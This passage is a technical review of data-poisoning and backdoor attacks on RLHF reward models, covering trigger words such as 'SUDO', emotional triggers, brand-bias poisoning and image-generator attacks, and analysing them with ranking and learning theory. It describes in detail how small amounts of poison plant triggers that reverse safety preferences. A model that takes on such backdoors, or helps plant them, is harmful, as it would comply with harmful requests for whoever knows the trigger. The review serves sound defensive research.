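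Rando and Tramèr report one result for each model size and poison rate, without error bars. With 2,200 test pairs, the choice of pairs alone could shift a result by a point or two, and differences between training runs would add to that. The 13B model's accuracy with the trigger rose slightly between 3% and 4%, which suggests that differences of this size mean little. A fall of 30 points is far too large for such variation to explain.

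The two model sizes were about equally vulnerable. This is weak evidence about the effect of size in general, because both models belong to the same family and one is less than twice as large as the other. Rando and Tramèr call for tests on larger models.

The attacker did not need to choose the data carefully. Poisoning random conversations was more effective at 0.5% than poisoning only the most harmful ones or only those about murder, and about equally effective at 5%. Six other triggers, including a single dollar sign and a row of question marks, gave similar results on the 7B model. But the experiment assumes that nobody checks the labels, and getting the backdoor into the trained policy took about ten times as much poison as getting it into the reward model.

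### Favouring a response, a brand or a style

The 0.3% figure comes from an attack without a trigger. Wu and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, a public dataset of about 30,000 question–answer pairs labeled for harmlessness, and a reward model based on Meta's earlier LLaMA-7B model. They flipped labels to promote or demote one chosen response. To make the task as hard as possible, they promoted the response that a clean reward model had scored lowest and demoted the one it had scored highest. They measured the success of promotion by the share of other responses that the target equalled or outscored, and reversed this measure for demotion.

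At a poison rate of 0.3%, both attacks reached 100%, and accuracy on ordinary test comparisons barely fell. Wu and colleagues do not give the number of flipped labels, but 0.3% of 30,000 is 90. They ran this experiment only once because of the computation required, but repeated each of their other experiments five times.

The researchers attribute much of the result to the dataset. It draws on a fairly small set of prompts and responses, so identical responses appear in many comparisons, and a few flipped labels can outweigh much of the evidence about a target. The same kinds of attack were less successful elsewhere. In two of three tasks with simulated robots, the best attack for promoting a target had a success rate only slightly above 50% at a poison rate of 10%. With a neural network trained on Amazon product reviews, the success rate was 60% to 70% at a poison rate of 1% and reached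 100% at 5%. The 0.3% poison rate therefore reflects the repetition in one dataset as well as the weakness of reward models, and a dataset with more varied responses might require a higher rate.

Baumgärtner and colleagues tried to bias a reward model towards any reply that mentions a chosen entity in a chosen tone. They used six entities (Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell), each with a positive and a negative version. They used PaLM 2, a Google language model, to generate poisoned replies that resembled ones people had preferred but also mentioned the entity. They then added pairs containing these replies to two datasets and trained reward models with 3 billion parameters, based on Google's FLAN-T5.

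One dataset was the part of Anthropic's data in which annotators had chosen the more helpful response. The other was Stanford Human Preferences, in which preferences are inferred from Reddit votes. The main test paired a poisoned reply with the reply people had preferred, a kind of pair the reward models had not seen in training.

| | Anthropic helpfulness data | Reddit data |
|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons | 43,835 | 348,718 |
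| Inserted comparisons | 2,000 (4.6%) | 3,500 (1%) |
| Clean reward model prefers the poisoned reply | 22.2% | 64.7% |
| Poisoned reward model prefers the poisoned reply | 87.8% | 89.8% |
| Clean accuracy before poisoning | 71.8% | 72.6% |
| Clean accuracy after poisoning | 71.8% | 72.7% |

The two poisoned models have almost the same final preference rates, but their clean baselines were far apart. The clean model trained on Reddit data already preferred PaLM 2's replies almost two-thirds of the time, perhaps because they were better written than the average Reddit comment. The 1% attack therefore raised the rate by 25 percentage points, compared with 66 for the 4.6% attack.

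Some of the bias may have little to do with the entity. On the Anthropic data, adding a brand name usually made a reply longer, and a rule that always picks the longer reply would choose the poisoned one 77% of the time. To test what the models had learned, Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced each entity with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola. The preference for the poisoned reply fell from 88% to 64% on the Anthropic data, and from 90% to 75% on the Reddit data. The name mattered, but the models had also learned to favour something the altered replies still shared, such as length, style or the mention of a similar company.

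These averages cover 12 separately poisoned models per dataset, one for each combination of entity and tone. The results therefore show variation between targets but not between repeated runs. On the Anthropic data, the weakest and strongest results both involved Coca-Cola. The model poisoned to favour criticism of the drink preferred critical replies 71% of the time, while the one poisoned to favour praise preferred positive replies 97% of the time. A smaller version of FLAN-T5 was just as biased on the Reddit data (90%) but less so on the Anthropic data (74%).

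An attacker who did not care about tone would need less poison. About half of the inserted pairs were meant to teach the reward model to reject mentions of the entity in the wrong tone. When Baumgärtner and colleagues left these out, 1,000 pairs (2.3%) on the Anthropic data and 2,000 pairs (0.6%) on the Reddit data were enough to make the reward models prefer the poisoned reply at least 98% of the time. But these models also favoured replies that mentioned the entity in the wrong tone over the replies that people had preferred, again in at least 98% of cases. Each extra condition in the attacker's goal seems to require additional examples.

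A general bias in style was the hardest goal in this early work. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a reward model favour longer answers, which take more computation to generate. They used a larger dataset from the same family as the one Wu and colleagues chose, with about 330,000 comparisons, and again based the reward model on LLaMA-7B. Their attack, RankPoison, flipped 5% of the labels, or about 16,500. The share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the longer answer higher rose only from 41.5% to 50.2%. Its accuracy at picking the safer answer fell from 69.9% to 69.0%.

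This attack used nearly 80 times as many corrupted comparisons as the smallest attack by Rando and Tramèr, but shifted the outcome of its test pairs less than a third as far. The effect was much larger when Wang and colleagues flipped labels only on questions that begin with "How". The share of pairs in which the reward model preferred the longer answer rose from 32.9% to 64.8% on these questions and barely changed on others. Because "How" is a common word, this backdoor was easier to notice than one that depends on a secret word. A developer who tested different types of question separately could discover that the model's accuracy at picking the safer answer had fallen from 71% to 60% on ordinary questions that begin with "How". Wang and colleagues report a single result for each of these settings.

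### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

A secret word such as "SUDO" limits an attacker because it stands out in the training data and works only for people who know it. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the secret word with an emotion. They wanted a model that would help with violent requests whenever the user sounded angry, even if the user's words had never appeared in training. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write more than 5,000 angry sentences and set aside 560 of them for testing.

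Dutta and colleagues poisoned the same Anthropic harmlessness data that Rando and Tramèr had used, at rates of 1% and 10%, by adding angry sentences to violent prompts and reversing the labels. At 1%, which is about 425 comparisons, the poisoned data contained 100 different angry sentences. An 8-billion-parameter model from Meta's later Llama 3.1 family then gave harmful answers to 72% of violent requests that came with unfamiliar angry sentences. At 10%, it did so for 86%. Harmful answers to ordinary prompts were much rarer, at 24% and 28%. The backdoor worked equally well with angry sentences on topics absent from the training data. A similar attack that used fear instead of anger also worked with unseen wording. Dutta and colleagues report a margin for each result, usually no more than two and a half points.

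The 72% figure overstates the effect of the anger trigger. Dutta and colleagues also poisoned a model at the same 1% rate with "SUDO" alone, and it gave harmful answers to 48% of the same angry requests, although its training data contained no angry triggers. The angry sentences in the training data therefore account for about 24 of the 72 percentage points.

Most of these experiments used DPO, which has no separate reward model. Dutta and colleagues also tried PPO with a poisoned reward model on two smaller language models. At a 1% poison rate, the resulting policies gave harmful answers to 57% and 66% of violent requests with unfamiliar angry sentences, somewhat less than under DPO. These percentages measure the policies' answers, so they are not directly comparable with a reward model's accuracy.

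Image generators are also a target. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 14 popular models and found that developers had used RLHF in every one released since August 2025 with a public technical report. A reward model for images works much like one for text, except that people choose between two images. Duan and colleagues' attack, BadReward, makes an image generator include a chosen concept whenever a trigger appears in the prompt.

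In one version of this attack, the attacker only submits pairs of images, and annotators honestly label which one they prefer. One of the images looks ordinary to a person, but the network that converts images into numbers for the reward model represents it much like a picture of the target concept. When annotators choose that image because it looks better, they unknowingly teach the reward model to favour the concept. The attacker has to know the reward model's design and have access to its image network, but many reward models use networks that anyone can download. Duan and colleagues report success rates of up to 97% on two versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and describe the necessary poison rate as extremely low.

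Ranking theory has no close equivalent of this attack. Its theorems measure corruption by the number of false comparisons, and this attack uses none. An honest comparison in a ranking is sound evidence about both items, but in a reward model it can also change the score of a third item that the network represents in a similar way.

Other recent work stays closer to the early designs. *SAFER* (2025) links individual preference labels to features inside the reward model, and uses those links both to poison the data with small changes and to clean it. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes an attack similar to Rando and Tramèr's, in which a trigger teaches the reward model to prefer compliance with harmful requests. It also points to a limit on all such attacks. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer training algorithm, can score responses by a fixed rule,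 such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct, in which case there are no preference labels to poison. GRPO alone offers no protection, however, because Duan and colleagues' attack succeeded against a version that used a learned reward model.

There is little evidence that the poison rate needed to bias a reward model has changed. Dutta and colleagues tested only 1% and 10%, and *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), which adapts the PoisonBench set-up, used 10%. Neither study tested lower rates, so their results do not show that smaller amounts would have failed. The lowest stated rates among these attacks are still the 0.3% and 0.5% from 2023 and 2024. The success at 1% on Llama 3.1 suggests that the newer model had no special resistance. All of the reward-model accuracy figures come from models with at most 13 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about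 the much larger models that leading companies now train.

### What each study counts as success

The early studies are easier to compare if their results are all expressed as the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the attacker's preferred response higher. For Rando and Tramèr, this share is 100% minus the reward model's accuracy when the trigger is present.

| Study | Corrupted comparisons | What the test pairs contain | Without poison | With poison |
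|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | About 90 (0.3%) | One promoted response against other responses | Close to 0% | 100% |
| Rando and Tramèr, 7B | 212 (0.5%) | A harmful and a safer response, after the trigger | 27% | 58% |
| Rando and Tramèr, 7B | About 2,100 (5%) | A harmful and a safer response, after the trigger | 27% | 72% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Reddit data | 3,500 (1%) | A reply with the entity and the reply people preferred | 65% | 90% |
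| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Anthropic data | 2,000 (4.6%) | A reply with the entity and the reply people preferred | 22% | 88% |
| Wang and colleagues, all questions | About 16,500 (5%) | A longer and a shorter answer | 42% | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues, "How" questions | About 16,500 (5%) | A longer and a shorter answer | 33% | 65% |

The amount of poison an attack appears to need depends on how success is defined. If success means winning most of the test pairs, 212 comparisons were enough for Rando and Tramèr, while 16,500 were barely enough to create a general bias towards longer answers. The clean model trained on Reddit data met the same standard without any poison. If success means reversing nearly all of the reward model's judgements, Rando and Tramèr needed about 5% poison instead of 0.5%. The 100% result of Wu and colleagues meets the strictest standard for a single response,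 but the reward model could still rank every other response correctly.

Most of these studies also measure stealth by requiring clean accuracy to stay roughly the same. This is a weak check because the clean reward models already disagreed with people on about a quarter of ordinary pairs, so a small decline would be easy to overlook. Wu and colleagues suggest that even a drop of more than 10% need not arouse suspicion, because people's preferences differ so much.

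The newer studies mostly judge what the trained model produces rather than which response it prefers. In the DPO experiments in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, two language models learned to prefer the attacker's response on nearly all of the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts.

A still more demanding goal is to make the trained model follow a complete policy chosen by the attacker. Nika and colleagues (2025) analysed this goal mathematically for attackers who insert comparisons. They found that it may take a large set of poisoned data, according to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. Their result is compatible with the experiments, where the attackers wanted to change only one kind of behaviour.

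## The view that the attacker's narrow target explains the gap

Each attacker in these experiments wanted to change one kind of judgement and leave the others unchanged, whereas ranking theorems concern the scores of a whole list. On this view the two sets of figures are consistent, because a method can stay accurate overall under heavy corruption and still be wrong about the few inputs an attacker picked.

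The results of Rando and Tramèr fit this view well. Their reward models ranked ordinary responses about as accurately with 10% of the training data poisoned as with none, but poisoning 0.5% was enough to reverse most judgements when the trigger was present. The 10% result is only weak evidence of general robustness, because none of the poisoned data targeted ordinary prompts.

### Average error and error on a target

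Suppose a theorem guarantees that a trained model is wrong on at most a share η of ordinary inputs. Let R be any set of inputs, and P(R) the probability that an ordinary input belongs to it. The overall error then has two parts:

overall error = P(R) × (error on R) + (1 − P(R)) × (error elsewhere)

If P(R) is no larger than η, the model can be wrong about everything in R and still satisfy the guarantee, as long as it is right about everything else. A model guaranteed to be 99% accurate may therefore fail completely on a topic that makes up 1% of prompts.

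A secret trigger is much rarer than that in ordinary prompts, although the attacker can type it every time. If it occurs in one ordinary prompt in 100,000, reversing every judgement after the trigger adds at most 0.001 percentage points to the overall error. A test on 2,200 ordinary comparisons has about a 98% chance of containing no triggered prompt. A test on a million would contain about ten, but a reward model that is right 73% of the time would also make about 270,000 ordinary errors on it.

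Some theorems about ranking cover individual items, not just averages. The 25% threshold of Agarwal and colleagues protects every item's score, but not against an attacker who concentrates false labels on a few items.

### The local poison rate

It therefore makes sense to measure corruption where the attacker concentrates it. The local poison rate is the attacker's share of only those comparisons that bear on the target. If k corrupted and m honest comparisons bear on it, then

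local poison rate = k / (k + m)

The ordinary poison rate instead divides k by the size of the whole dataset. In Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack, the two rates are as far apart as possible, assuming no honest annotator wrote "SUDO".

| Training comparisons | Total | Corrupted | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42,530 | 212 | 0.5% |
| With the trigger | 212 | 212 | 100% |
| Without the trigger | 42,318 | 0 | 0% |

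Ranking theory gives no reason to expect a method to withstand this. Agarwal and colleagues do not discuss triggers or reward models, so applying their theorem here is an extrapolation, though a simple one. A response to a prompt counts as one item, and the same response to that prompt with "SUDO" added counts as another. Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so each triggered prompt forms a separate comparison graph with two items and one edge. The cut-majority condition requires honest edges to outnumber false ones across every division of the items, and here the only edge is false, so the condition fails for all 212 prompts. No ranking method could recover the right order of those responses, however many honest comparisons the rest of the dataset has.

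This argument depends on counting triggered prompts as new items. An analyst who took "SUDO" for a typing error could ignore it and pool all the comparisons between safer and more harmful responses. The 42,318 honest records would then outweigh the 212 false ones. The analyst cannot tell from the data which treatment is right, because some words at the end of a prompt, such as "in French", do change which response is better.

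How many correctly labelled comparisons with the trigger would restore a majority? If every honest label is correct, the answer is 213, or another 0.5% of the dataset. But honest annotators often disagree. Suppose each honest label is correct with probability p. Then m honest labels produce a lead of about m(2p − 1) for the correct answer, and this has to exceed the k false labels:

m > k / (2p − 1)

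With p = 0.75, the developer needs only 425 honest comparisons, or 1% of the dataset, but would have to know the trigger to write them.

Adding ordinary data is no substitute, because doubling the dataset with honest comparisons that lack the trigger would halve the overall poison rate but leave the local rate at 100%. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) gives evidence that such data can even help the attacker. In one experiment, a language model fine-tuned only on poisoned examples never showed the intended behaviour of answering in German. The behaviour appeared once the researchers mixed in clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, and grew stronger as they added more. The proposed explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples can learn to associate the behaviour with the task, whereas clean examples of that task make the trigger a better predictor than the task.

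These experiments used fine-tuning on example answers, so reward models may behave differently. They also suggest that the local poison rate alone does not determine the effect, which ranged from nothing to a working backdoor even though the rate was 100% throughout.

Wu and colleagues suggest collecting many labels for each pair of responses and taking the majority vote, which can lower the local corruption rate without any knowledge of the trigger. If honest labels are independent and correct three-quarters of the time, two of them outvote a single false label in 56% of cases, and four do so in 74%. The method fails if the attacker controls most of the people who judge a given pair, and it multiplies the cost of annotation.

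### Many near-copies of one response

The attack behind the 0.3% figure used no trigger. Its target response also appeared in honest comparisons, so the local poison rate was not automatically 100%. The attacker had to find and flip the comparisons that mattered.

To do this, Wu and colleagues ranked comparisons by their distance from the target. To promote a response, they flipped comparisons until the budget ran out, starting with those whose losing response was most similar to it. On the language-model data, they measured similarity either by the difference between the scores a clean reward model gave the two responses or by the distance between the network's internal representations of them. The two measures worked about equally well.

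The researchers attribute the 0.3% result to repetition in the dataset, which suits this method because a target often has many near-copies. If a target and its near-copies lost 60 comparisons, 90 flips would be more than enough to reverse them all. The local poison rate would then be 100%, even though the attacker had changed only 0.3% of the labels.

This account is plausible, but the researchers do not report how many near-copies their targets had, so the actual local rate is unknown. They also say that flipping any subset of the near-copies works well. If that includes small subsets, a count of votes cannot explain the result. A target that lost all 60 comparisons would still lose 40 after 20 flips, and its Bradley–Terry score from those results would remain low.

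Another of their experiments raises the same doubt. In simulated-robot and video-game tasks, they let the attacker see and alter only part of the dataset. This limits the local poison rate, because the attacker can't alter honest comparisons near the target that fall outside that part. The attack's success rate fell only slowly as the visible part shrank.

### How much error targeted poisoning makes unavoidable

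Choosing the better of two responses is a yes-or-no classification problem, so results about classifiers are relevant to reward models. Unlike ranking theorems, these results cover inputs that never appeared in training. Several concern an adversary who knows which input the classifier will face and corrupts the training data to make the classifier misclassify it.

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) shows that learning remains possible if the corrupted share of the data shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. If the share stays constant, however small, an adversary can defeat any learner that would become fully accurate on clean data.

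The proof uses points on two parallel circles, one above the other. The true label is positive on the upper circle and negative on the lower one, and the learner has to separate them with a plane through the midpoint between the circles. The adversary flips every label on a short arc around the target and on the diametrically opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane now fits all the labels. The corrupted data are identical to clean data for which the tilted plane is correct, so a learner that would succeed on that clean data must get the target wrong here.

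Almost any point can be the target, so the error against such an adversary approaches 100%. Each attack damages only two short arcs, where the local poison rate is 100%, and the classifier stays accurate everywhere else. Gao and colleagues contrast this with a 2002 result for adversaries who do not know the target. Against them, some learner keeps the average error proportional to the corrupted share, so corrupting one example in a thousand does little harm.

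A learner can withstand the circle attack by giving up some accuracy on clean data. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that splits the training data into many small groups, trains a classifier on each, and lets the classifiers vote. For 212 corrupted examples among 42,530, the method uses 1,484 groups of 28 or 29 examples, so the adversary can spoil at most one classifier in seven. But each classifier learns from fewer than 30 examples, so it misses fine detail, whether true or false.

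They prove that the lowest achievable error is proportional to η · d when some classifier in the class fits the clean data perfectly. Here η is the corrupted share of the data, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is by the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way.

The proof that no learner can do better relies on rare inputs. Most of the data concern a single common input, while each of d − 1 others occurs with probability η/2. With 42,530 examples and η = 0.5%, a given rare input appears about 106 times, so an adversary with 212 changes can usually relabel every copy. The labels of different inputs are unrelated, so the learner can't infer the true label from the rest of the data and has to guess. A larger d means more rare inputs and a higher chance that the test input is one of them.

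These theorems rule out a general promise of safety for flexible models, but they are too coarse to predict how a particular reward model will behave on real data. Hanneke and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of 42ηd, which exceeds 100% at η = 0.5% once the VC dimension d reaches 5. Large neural networks have a far higher VC dimension, so the limit guarantees nothing for them. The lower limit holds only for worst-case data.

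Preference data are also noisy, and noise helps a targeted attacker. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) show that when even the best classifier makes some errors, the unavoidable extra error is about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. The square root of a small number is much larger than the number itself, so √0.005 is about 0.07, or 14 times as large as 0.005.

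Their analysis uses d biased coins. The training data record many tosses of each coin, and the learner must predict one more toss of a coin chosen at random. An adversary who may alter a share η of all the records can make every alteration to the chosen coin's records. That coin accounts for only about 1/d of the data, so the poison rate among its records is about ηd. With 100 coins, an overall poison rate of 0.5% lets the adversary alter half of the records for any one coin.

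A single coin shows why noise matters. In 42,530 tosses of a fair coin, heads typically leads or trails by about 200, and the adversary can reverse a lead of that size by altering just over 100 records. If the adversary knows the next toss in advance, it can therefore make a learner that always predicts the more common side wrong nearly every time. Predicting from a small random sample of the records is safer, because at η = 0.5% a sample of 200 contains about one altered record on average, too few to reverse the typical lead of about 14. Hanneke and colleagues showed that an adversary can defeat any deterministic learner on noisy data like these. Chornomaz and colleagues later proved that randomized learners can avoid this and keep the extra error to about √(dη).

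*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a particular input right, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of size N. For N = 42,530, the limit is 212 poisoned examples when n is about 200, and learning to judge which of two responses is less harmful plausibly takes at least that many clean examples. The comparison is rough because the conjecture leaves a constant factor unspecified. If the conjecture is right, inputs that are harder to learn are more vulnerable, and average accuracy reveals little about the most vulnerable ones.

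### Prompts that the attacker never poisoned

The main objection to the narrow-target view is that the backdoor works on prompts the attacker never poisoned. None of Rando and Tramèr's triggered test prompts appeared in the training data, so the responses to them would be items without edges in a comparison graph. Ranking theory assigns such items no scores, and the local poison rate for each prompt would be undefined. Yet after training on 212 poisoned comparisons, the 7B reward model scored the more harmful response higher in 58% of the test pairs.

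The local poison rate for these prompts is 100% only if all prompts with "SUDO" count as one target, a grouping that looks natural to someone who already knows about the attack. For example, a new prompt might ask how to pick a lock and end with "SUDO". The training comparisons closest to it in topic are about theft and burglary, and roughly 0.5% of them are poisoned. The closest by final word are the 212 false comparisons. The local rate is therefore either roughly 0.5% or 100%, depending on which kind of similarity guides the reward model.

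The problem is clearer when the attacker poisons a single topic. When Rando and Tramèr placed the trigger only on prompts about murder, at a poison rate of 1%, the 7B model's accuracy on the triggered test set fell from 73% to 36%. Even if the trigger reversed every judgement on murder prompts, they would have to make up about four-fifths of the test set to account for the whole drop. The reward model must have applied the reversal to other topics, for which the attacker had supplied no comparisons. The emotional trigger of Dutta and colleagues spread similarly, working with angry sentences absent from the training data.

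The local poison rate also does not explain the strength of the backdoor. In the experiments with "SUDO" on random prompts, the rate was 100% whether the attacker poisoned 212 comparisons or 4,253, yet the larger attack came much closer to reversing every judgement.

The more than 42,000 honest records gave so little protection when the trigger was present because none of them contained it. Counting comparisons explains this, but it cannot explain why the reversal spread from 212 prompts to thousands of others, because that depends on how the network generalises.

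## The view that spare model capacity explains the gap

A Bradley–Terry ranking of 100 items has 99 free parameters, and ordinary comparisons between the items determine all of them. A reward model has billions of parameters, far more than it needs to imitate people's judgements of ordinary responses. On the capacity view, attackers exploit this surplus, because the model can learn their rule in addition to the true one without getting worse on ordinary prompts. A ranking method has no spare parameters, so a false pattern has to compete with the honest data.

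Spare capacity would also explain why 212 poisoned prompts affected thousands of others, which the narrow-target view could not. If the network uses that capacity to learn one general rule, "reverse the order after SUDO", the rule applies to every prompt with the trigger.

### Room for a second rule

Manoj and Blum (2021) formalized this idea for yes-or-no classifiers in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. Their example is a spam filter. An attacker takes ordinary spam emails, adds an inconspicuous mark such as a special character, labels them "not spam" and adds them to the training data. The attacker wants the filter to sort unmarked mail correctly but let through any marked spam.

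In their threat model, the attacker knows the true classifier and the distribution of ordinary inputs, and chooses a trigger that does not change an input's true label. The attacker draws random inputs with one label, adds the trigger, flips their labels and inserts them into the training set, but cannot change the clean examples. The learner picks whichever classifier in a given class makes the fewest errors on the combined data. For the attack to succeed, some classifier in the class must fit the clean and poisoned examples without error. The classifier the learner picks must also give the attacker's label to almost all new inputs with the trigger, however many clean examples there are.

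Whether the attacker can achieve this depends on the memorization capacity. Let f be the true classifier, and let X₁, …, Xₖ be sets of inputs that do not overlap. The class can memorize these sets on top of f if, for every way of assigning a label bᵢ to each set, it contains a classifier g with

g(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and g(x) = f(x) with probability 1 for an ordinary input x

The memorization capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. It can be zero, and it never exceeds the VC dimension.

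A linear classifier with two inputs shows how spare capacity arises. Suppose that x₁ lies between −5 and 5 in ordinary data, that x₂ is always 0, and that the true label is the sign of x₁. The trigger sets x₂ to 1. The classifier sign(x₁ + 10x₂) is correct on all ordinary inputs because the second term is 0. With the trigger, the sum is at least 5, so the answer is always positive. Changing +10 to −10 makes it always negative. Linear classifiers therefore have room for at least one extra pattern here. In general, if ordinary data occupy only s of d dimensions, linear classifiers have a memorization capacity of at least d − s. If ordinary data occupy 100 of 1,000 dimensions, for example, an attacker could plant 900 backdoors at once.

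Manoj and Blum prove that an attack can succeed if the capacity is at least one, counting only sets that the attacker's triggers can produce. The attack is impossible if the capacity is zero, because every classifier in the class that gives triggered inputs the attacker's chosen label also makes mistakes on ordinary inputs.

The capacity depends on the data as well as the model. If ordinary inputs in the two-input example filled a disc around the origin, any tilt of the dividing line would mislabel a wedge of them, and the capacity would be zero. But some capacity can remain even when ordinary data cover every possible input. Suppose a classifier on the interval from 0 to 1 may change its answer up to 10 times, and the true classifier changes only 4 times. Each isolated exception uses two changes, so the six spare changes allow false answers at three single points, and an ordinary input has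 no chance of landing exactly on any of them.

The attacker does not even need to know which directions the data leave unused. If the number of dimensions d is at least a constant times

s log(s/δ) / γ²

then a trigger in a random direction works with probability at least 1 − δ. Here γ is the margin, the smallest distance between an ordinary input and the true classifier's boundary. A random direction of length 1 typically has a component of length √(s/d) within the s dimensions that the data use. For s = 100 and d = 1,000,000, this is 0.01. The trigger therefore hardly moves an input relative to the true boundary, while nearly all of its length lies where the classifier is free to respond to it. This fits the results of Rando and Tramèr, whose backdoor worked about as well with a dollar sign as with "SUDO", although words are not random directions.

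These theorems concern classification with noiseless labels. Manoj (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, restates them for the "realizable" setting, in which some classifier in the class makes no errors. Preference comparisons do not meet this condition, because annotators disagree. The theorems also assume a learner that minimises the number of errors, whereas developers train reward models by minimising the logistic loss. The results therefore do not apply directly to reward models, but a small calculation shows that the same idea works with noisy comparisons.

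### How a trigger reverses a preference

A reward model cannot use a trigger as simply as a spam filter can. Suppose it learned to add a bonus to the score whenever the prompt contains "SUDO". Both responses answer the same prompt, so both would receive the bonus, and it would cancel in the score difference. The trigger can change which response wins only if its effect depends on what the response contains. Statisticians call this an interaction. The simplest reward function with one is

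r(x, y) = a·h(y) + b·t(x)·h(y)

Let h(y) be 1 for the safer response and 0 for the more harmful one, and let t(x) be 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The safer response then outscores the more harmful one by a on ordinary prompts and by a + b on triggered ones.

Now fit this function to a dataset like the one in Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack, and assume that honest annotators pick the safer response three times in four. On the 42,318 ordinary comparisons, the best-fitting lead is a = log 3, or about 1.10. Honest annotators would have picked the safer response in 159 of the 212 triggered comparisons. After the attacker flips all 212 labels, it wins only 53 of them, so the best-fitting lead is log(53/159) = −log 3. Therefore

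b = −2 log 3, or about −2.20

The ordinary comparisons determine a, and the triggered ones determine a + b. Ten million more ordinary comparisons would leave b where it is.

Without the interaction term, a single number, a, has to fit all the data. The safer response wins about 31,792 of the 42,530 comparisons, so a = log(31,792/10,738), or about 1.085, compared with 1.099 on clean data. The predicted chance that a person prefers the safer response falls from 75% to 74.8%, with or without the trigger. To reverse the order, the attacker would have to flip more than a quarter of all comparisons, even if they flipped only those the safer response had won. With the interaction term, a single false comparison could reverse the order when the trigger is present, provided that no honest comparison contains the trigger and training does not limit the size of b.

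In both versions of the example, the local poison rate is 100%, but this rate matters only if the model can treat comparisons with the trigger separately from the rest.

In the example, the reversal also spreads to new prompts because b applies to all of them. A model with a separate b for each training prompt would have many more parameters, yet the attack would not affect prompts outside the training data. The spread depends on whether the model can represent the attacker's rule in a form that many prompts share, which cannot be inferred from the number of parameters.

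### Why the data also matter

The two-parameter example predicts the same complete reversal from 212 poisoned comparisons as from 4,253, whereas the real backdoor grew stronger as the poison rate rose. One likely reason is that training moves a network's weights only a limited distance from where they started. *Homeopathic Learning* includes a regression model that takes this into account. It has one weight for the training task and one for the trigger, and a penalty that pulls both back towards their original values. When the trigger appears in an unrelated prompt, the fraction of the attacker's behaviour that the model is expected to show is

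L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(u + q·m))

The number of poisoned examples is p, and the number of clean ones is m. The similarity q ranges from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, when they show the same task without the trigger. The constant c measures the pull on the trigger's weight, and u measures the pull on the task's weight. The model assumes that c is much larger than u, because a trigger is only a small part of a prompt, so its weight has to change more than the task's to have the same effect.

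With the illustrative values c = 1,500 and u = 50, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 76%. Without the clean examples, the penalty favours attributing the new behaviour to the task rather than to the trigger. However many clean examples there are, L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/p), so more poison still produces a stronger backdoor. The formula does not cover every case, since in one experiment a language model learned the behaviour from a large number of poisoned examples with no clean data.

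An experiment with a small image classifier shows the effect of data when capacity stays fixed. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They then added the patch to images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned, and the classifier read 9.8% of these as 7. When they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, this rose to 60.5%. The network had enough capacity for the backdoor in both cases, but it learned a rule that carried over to other digits only when the clean images separated the patch from the digits it appeared on.

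Reward models show the opposite case, in which nothing in the data leads the model to keep the attacker's rule separate. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) started with two open reward models of about 8 billion parameters each, already trained on 26 million comparisons. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 comparisons from a single field, either medicine or finance, in which the label always favoured harmful advice. The fine-tuning data contained no trigger and no clean comparisons.

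The original model, based on Llama 3.1, never preferred the harmful advice in the test pairs. After the medical training, it preferred the harmful advice in 86% of pairs from seven other fields, such as law and home safety, and after the financial training, in 97%. As a control, the researchers trained the same model to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, and it chose harmful advice in fewer than 10% of pairs overall. The harmful training also lowered the model's safety score on a standard benchmark from 96 to 85 or 90.

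Such a model presumably has enough capacity to treat medical questions as a special case, but the new preference spread beyond them. Spare capacity makes a hidden backdoor possible, but an attacker also needs training data that keep the backdoor hidden.

### Tests with more and less flexible models

Wu and colleagues compared a simple and a flexible reward model on the same preference data. They turned Amazon product ratings into comparisons between reviews, and used BERT, an older language model, to convert each review into a list of numbers. One reward model was a linear model, which took a weighted sum of these numbers, and the other was a three-layer neural network. To promote or demote a chosen review with 100% success, they had to flip 10% of the labels for the linear model but only 5% for the network.

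On clean data, the more flexible network ranked 92.3% of test comparisons correctly, only slightly more than the linear model's 91.5%. But the network fitted all of its training labels, while the linear model fitted 92.3% of them. A model that can fit every label can also fit the false ones, so this result is consistent with the capacity view.

This is only one comparison, on one dataset, though each figure is an average over five runs. Flipping comparisons involving similar reviews worked best against the network, while calculating each flip's effect on the learned reward worked best against the linear model. A better attack on the linear model might narrow the difference. The linear model is also a poor stand-in for one with no spare capacity, because BERT supplies hundreds of numbers per review and has already combined the words in complicated ways. A factor of two is also small compared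 with the gap between the two fields, since 25% is more than 80 times 0.3%.

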